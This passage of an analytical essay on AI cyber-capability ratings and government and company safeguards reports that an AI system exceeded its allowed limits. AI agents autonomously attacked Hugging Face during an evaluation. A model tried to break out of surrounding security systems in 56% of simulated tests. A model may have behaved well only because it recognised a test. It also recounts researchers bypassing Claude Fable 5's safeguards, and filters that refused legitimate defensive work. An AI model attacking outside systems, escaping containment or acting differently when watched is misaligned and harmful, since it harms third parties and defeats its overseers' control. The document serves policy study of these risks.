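Some of the slowdown came before the declaration. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that, earlier that week, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that a spokesperson later attributed the late release first to the pause after the Hugging Face incident and then to extra safety work.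 OpenAI hasn't said how many weeks each added. The declaration can't have delayed the release by more than 27 days, the time between the two.

The provisional declaration caused relatively little disruption because nobody outside OpenAI was relying on Astra yet. The company could restrict its own staff's use of Astra and prepare safeguards while testing continued. If it had waited until 1 September to start, staff would have used Astra under weaker controls for nearly four more weeks, and the release would probably have come later.

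After the release, much of the burden of Astra's safeguards fell on people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its default safeguards completed 2.4% of requests for code proving that a flaw is exploitable, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. It completed 92% for vetted users of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive work. For requests to simulate attacks for authorised testing, the rates were 7.4% with the default safeguards and 76.9% for Daybreak Blue users.

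GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, already completed only 5% and 8% of the same requests by default. Ordinary users had therefore lost nearly all of this help before any model reached Critical. The higher rating mainly kept them from fully using a better model.

The new monitoring affected a wider group. OpenAI warned that the monitoring could wrongly slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review the problem and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI didn't estimate how often the monitoring would disrupt legitimate work, so outsiders can't weigh the disruption against the protection.

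A safeguard's false alarms can matter most in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face, the company tried to use Anthropic's models to defend itself, but the models refused. Forlini reports that it had to use an open-source Chinese model instead. If a declaration leads to strict filters, defenders therefore need a quick way to get access, or the filters may help the attacker.

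### The Hugging Face incident as a test of ratings

The July attack raises the possibility that OpenAI had already failed to notice a model crossing a threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, as did an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. OpenAI had rated Sol High rather than Critical because, in tests, the model could find flaws and pieces of attacks but couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

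On one reading, the incident showed that this rating was too low. The agents planned and carried out an attack on a real company without anyone directing them, which looks a lot like the second condition for Critical. A real attack is stronger evidence of ability than a failed test. If Sol had already crossed the threshold, OpenAI's first Critical declaration came at least several weeks late and applied to the wrong model.

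On the other reading, OpenAI rated the model correctly but failed to contain it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the agents were working on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym and that OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. It also built a simulation in which models facing very hard tasks could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra is the more capable attacker, so the difference must come from how the models behave.

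This second argument has two weaknesses. Astra may have behaved well because it recognised the simulation as a test, and on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability elsewhere. More importantly, a model's behaviour can explain why it attacked Hugging Face, but the attack succeeded only because the agents also had the ability to get in.

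Whether that ability reached the Critical level depends on how well Hugging Face had protected its systems and how much each model contributed. Sol might have been unable to do it alone. OpenAI rates one model at a time, so its ratings could miss what a group of agents can do only by working together. The unreleased model is even harder to judge because, without a published rating, outsiders cannot tell whether it crossed a threshold that OpenAI missed.

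An independent team could investigate this by rebuilding the systems as they were in July and giving the two models the same goal, first separately and then together. If Sol succeeded alone and security experts agreed that the systems were hardened, OpenAI had failed to notice that Sol crossed the threshold. If only the unreleased model or the pair succeeded, Sol's rating could stand. No such test appears to have been published, and OpenAI's simulation is no substitute because it measured whether models would try a forbidden attack.

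The published evidence fits a containment failure better than a wrong rating for Sol. But after the attack, "does not reach Critical" was too confident, and "cannot be ruled out" would have been more accurate until someone had run such a test.

Even a correct High rating might have done little to protect Hugging Face. In February, OpenAI had noticed that its Preparedness Framework could be read as requiring safeguards for internal use of any model rated High for cyber. It said that it had meant only models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and admitted that it had no robust test of that ability. It already monitored internal use, but only after the fact, and recognised that this wasn't adequate to prevent harm. Five months later, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company.

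The consequences attached to a High rating were probably a bigger problem than the line between High and Critical. A model that can break into an ordinary company can do serious damage even if it can't defeat a hardened browser. Such a model needs strong isolation when a developer tests it with safeguards turned off, whatever its rating.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June, the US government made a much more disruptive decision about a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

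According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic already acknowledged the model's cyber abilities, so the dispute was about whether the safeguards worked.

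The government's order gave no specific details of its security concern, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026). The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and SecureBio describes officials as improvising through informal talks. By contrast, OpenAI publicly explained its concern about Astra within a day of reaching its conclusion, but gave no test results.

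Anthropic then tested whether the Amazon method had produced anything unusual. Several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. If this is right, the report showed a gap in Fable's safeguards but no ability that an attacker couldn't get from other models. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but others with access to the report and the models could repeat the comparison.

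The government lifted the controls in stages. It approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The company says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

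The government ended the measure after Anthropic changed the safeguards but did not withdraw it, and the Commerce Department kept the right to impose it again. The department had not published a threshold, so nobody could show that Fable had been below it. The new filter also caused Anthropic's users lasting inconvenience, because it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding.

The suspension disrupted customers far more than OpenAI's provisional declaration, which concerned a model they didn't have yet. Suspending a model already in use may still be justified in some cases. If a method had unlocked most of Mythos's abilities for anyone who tried it, even a few days' delay could have been dangerous. But officials need a way to distinguish that case from a minor gap.

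Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies to draft a system for scoring methods of bypassing safeguards. It would score each method on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score very low on added ability. A government could make the same comparison with older models before ordering a suspension, or during a short one. The result would give officials a clear reason to continue or stop.
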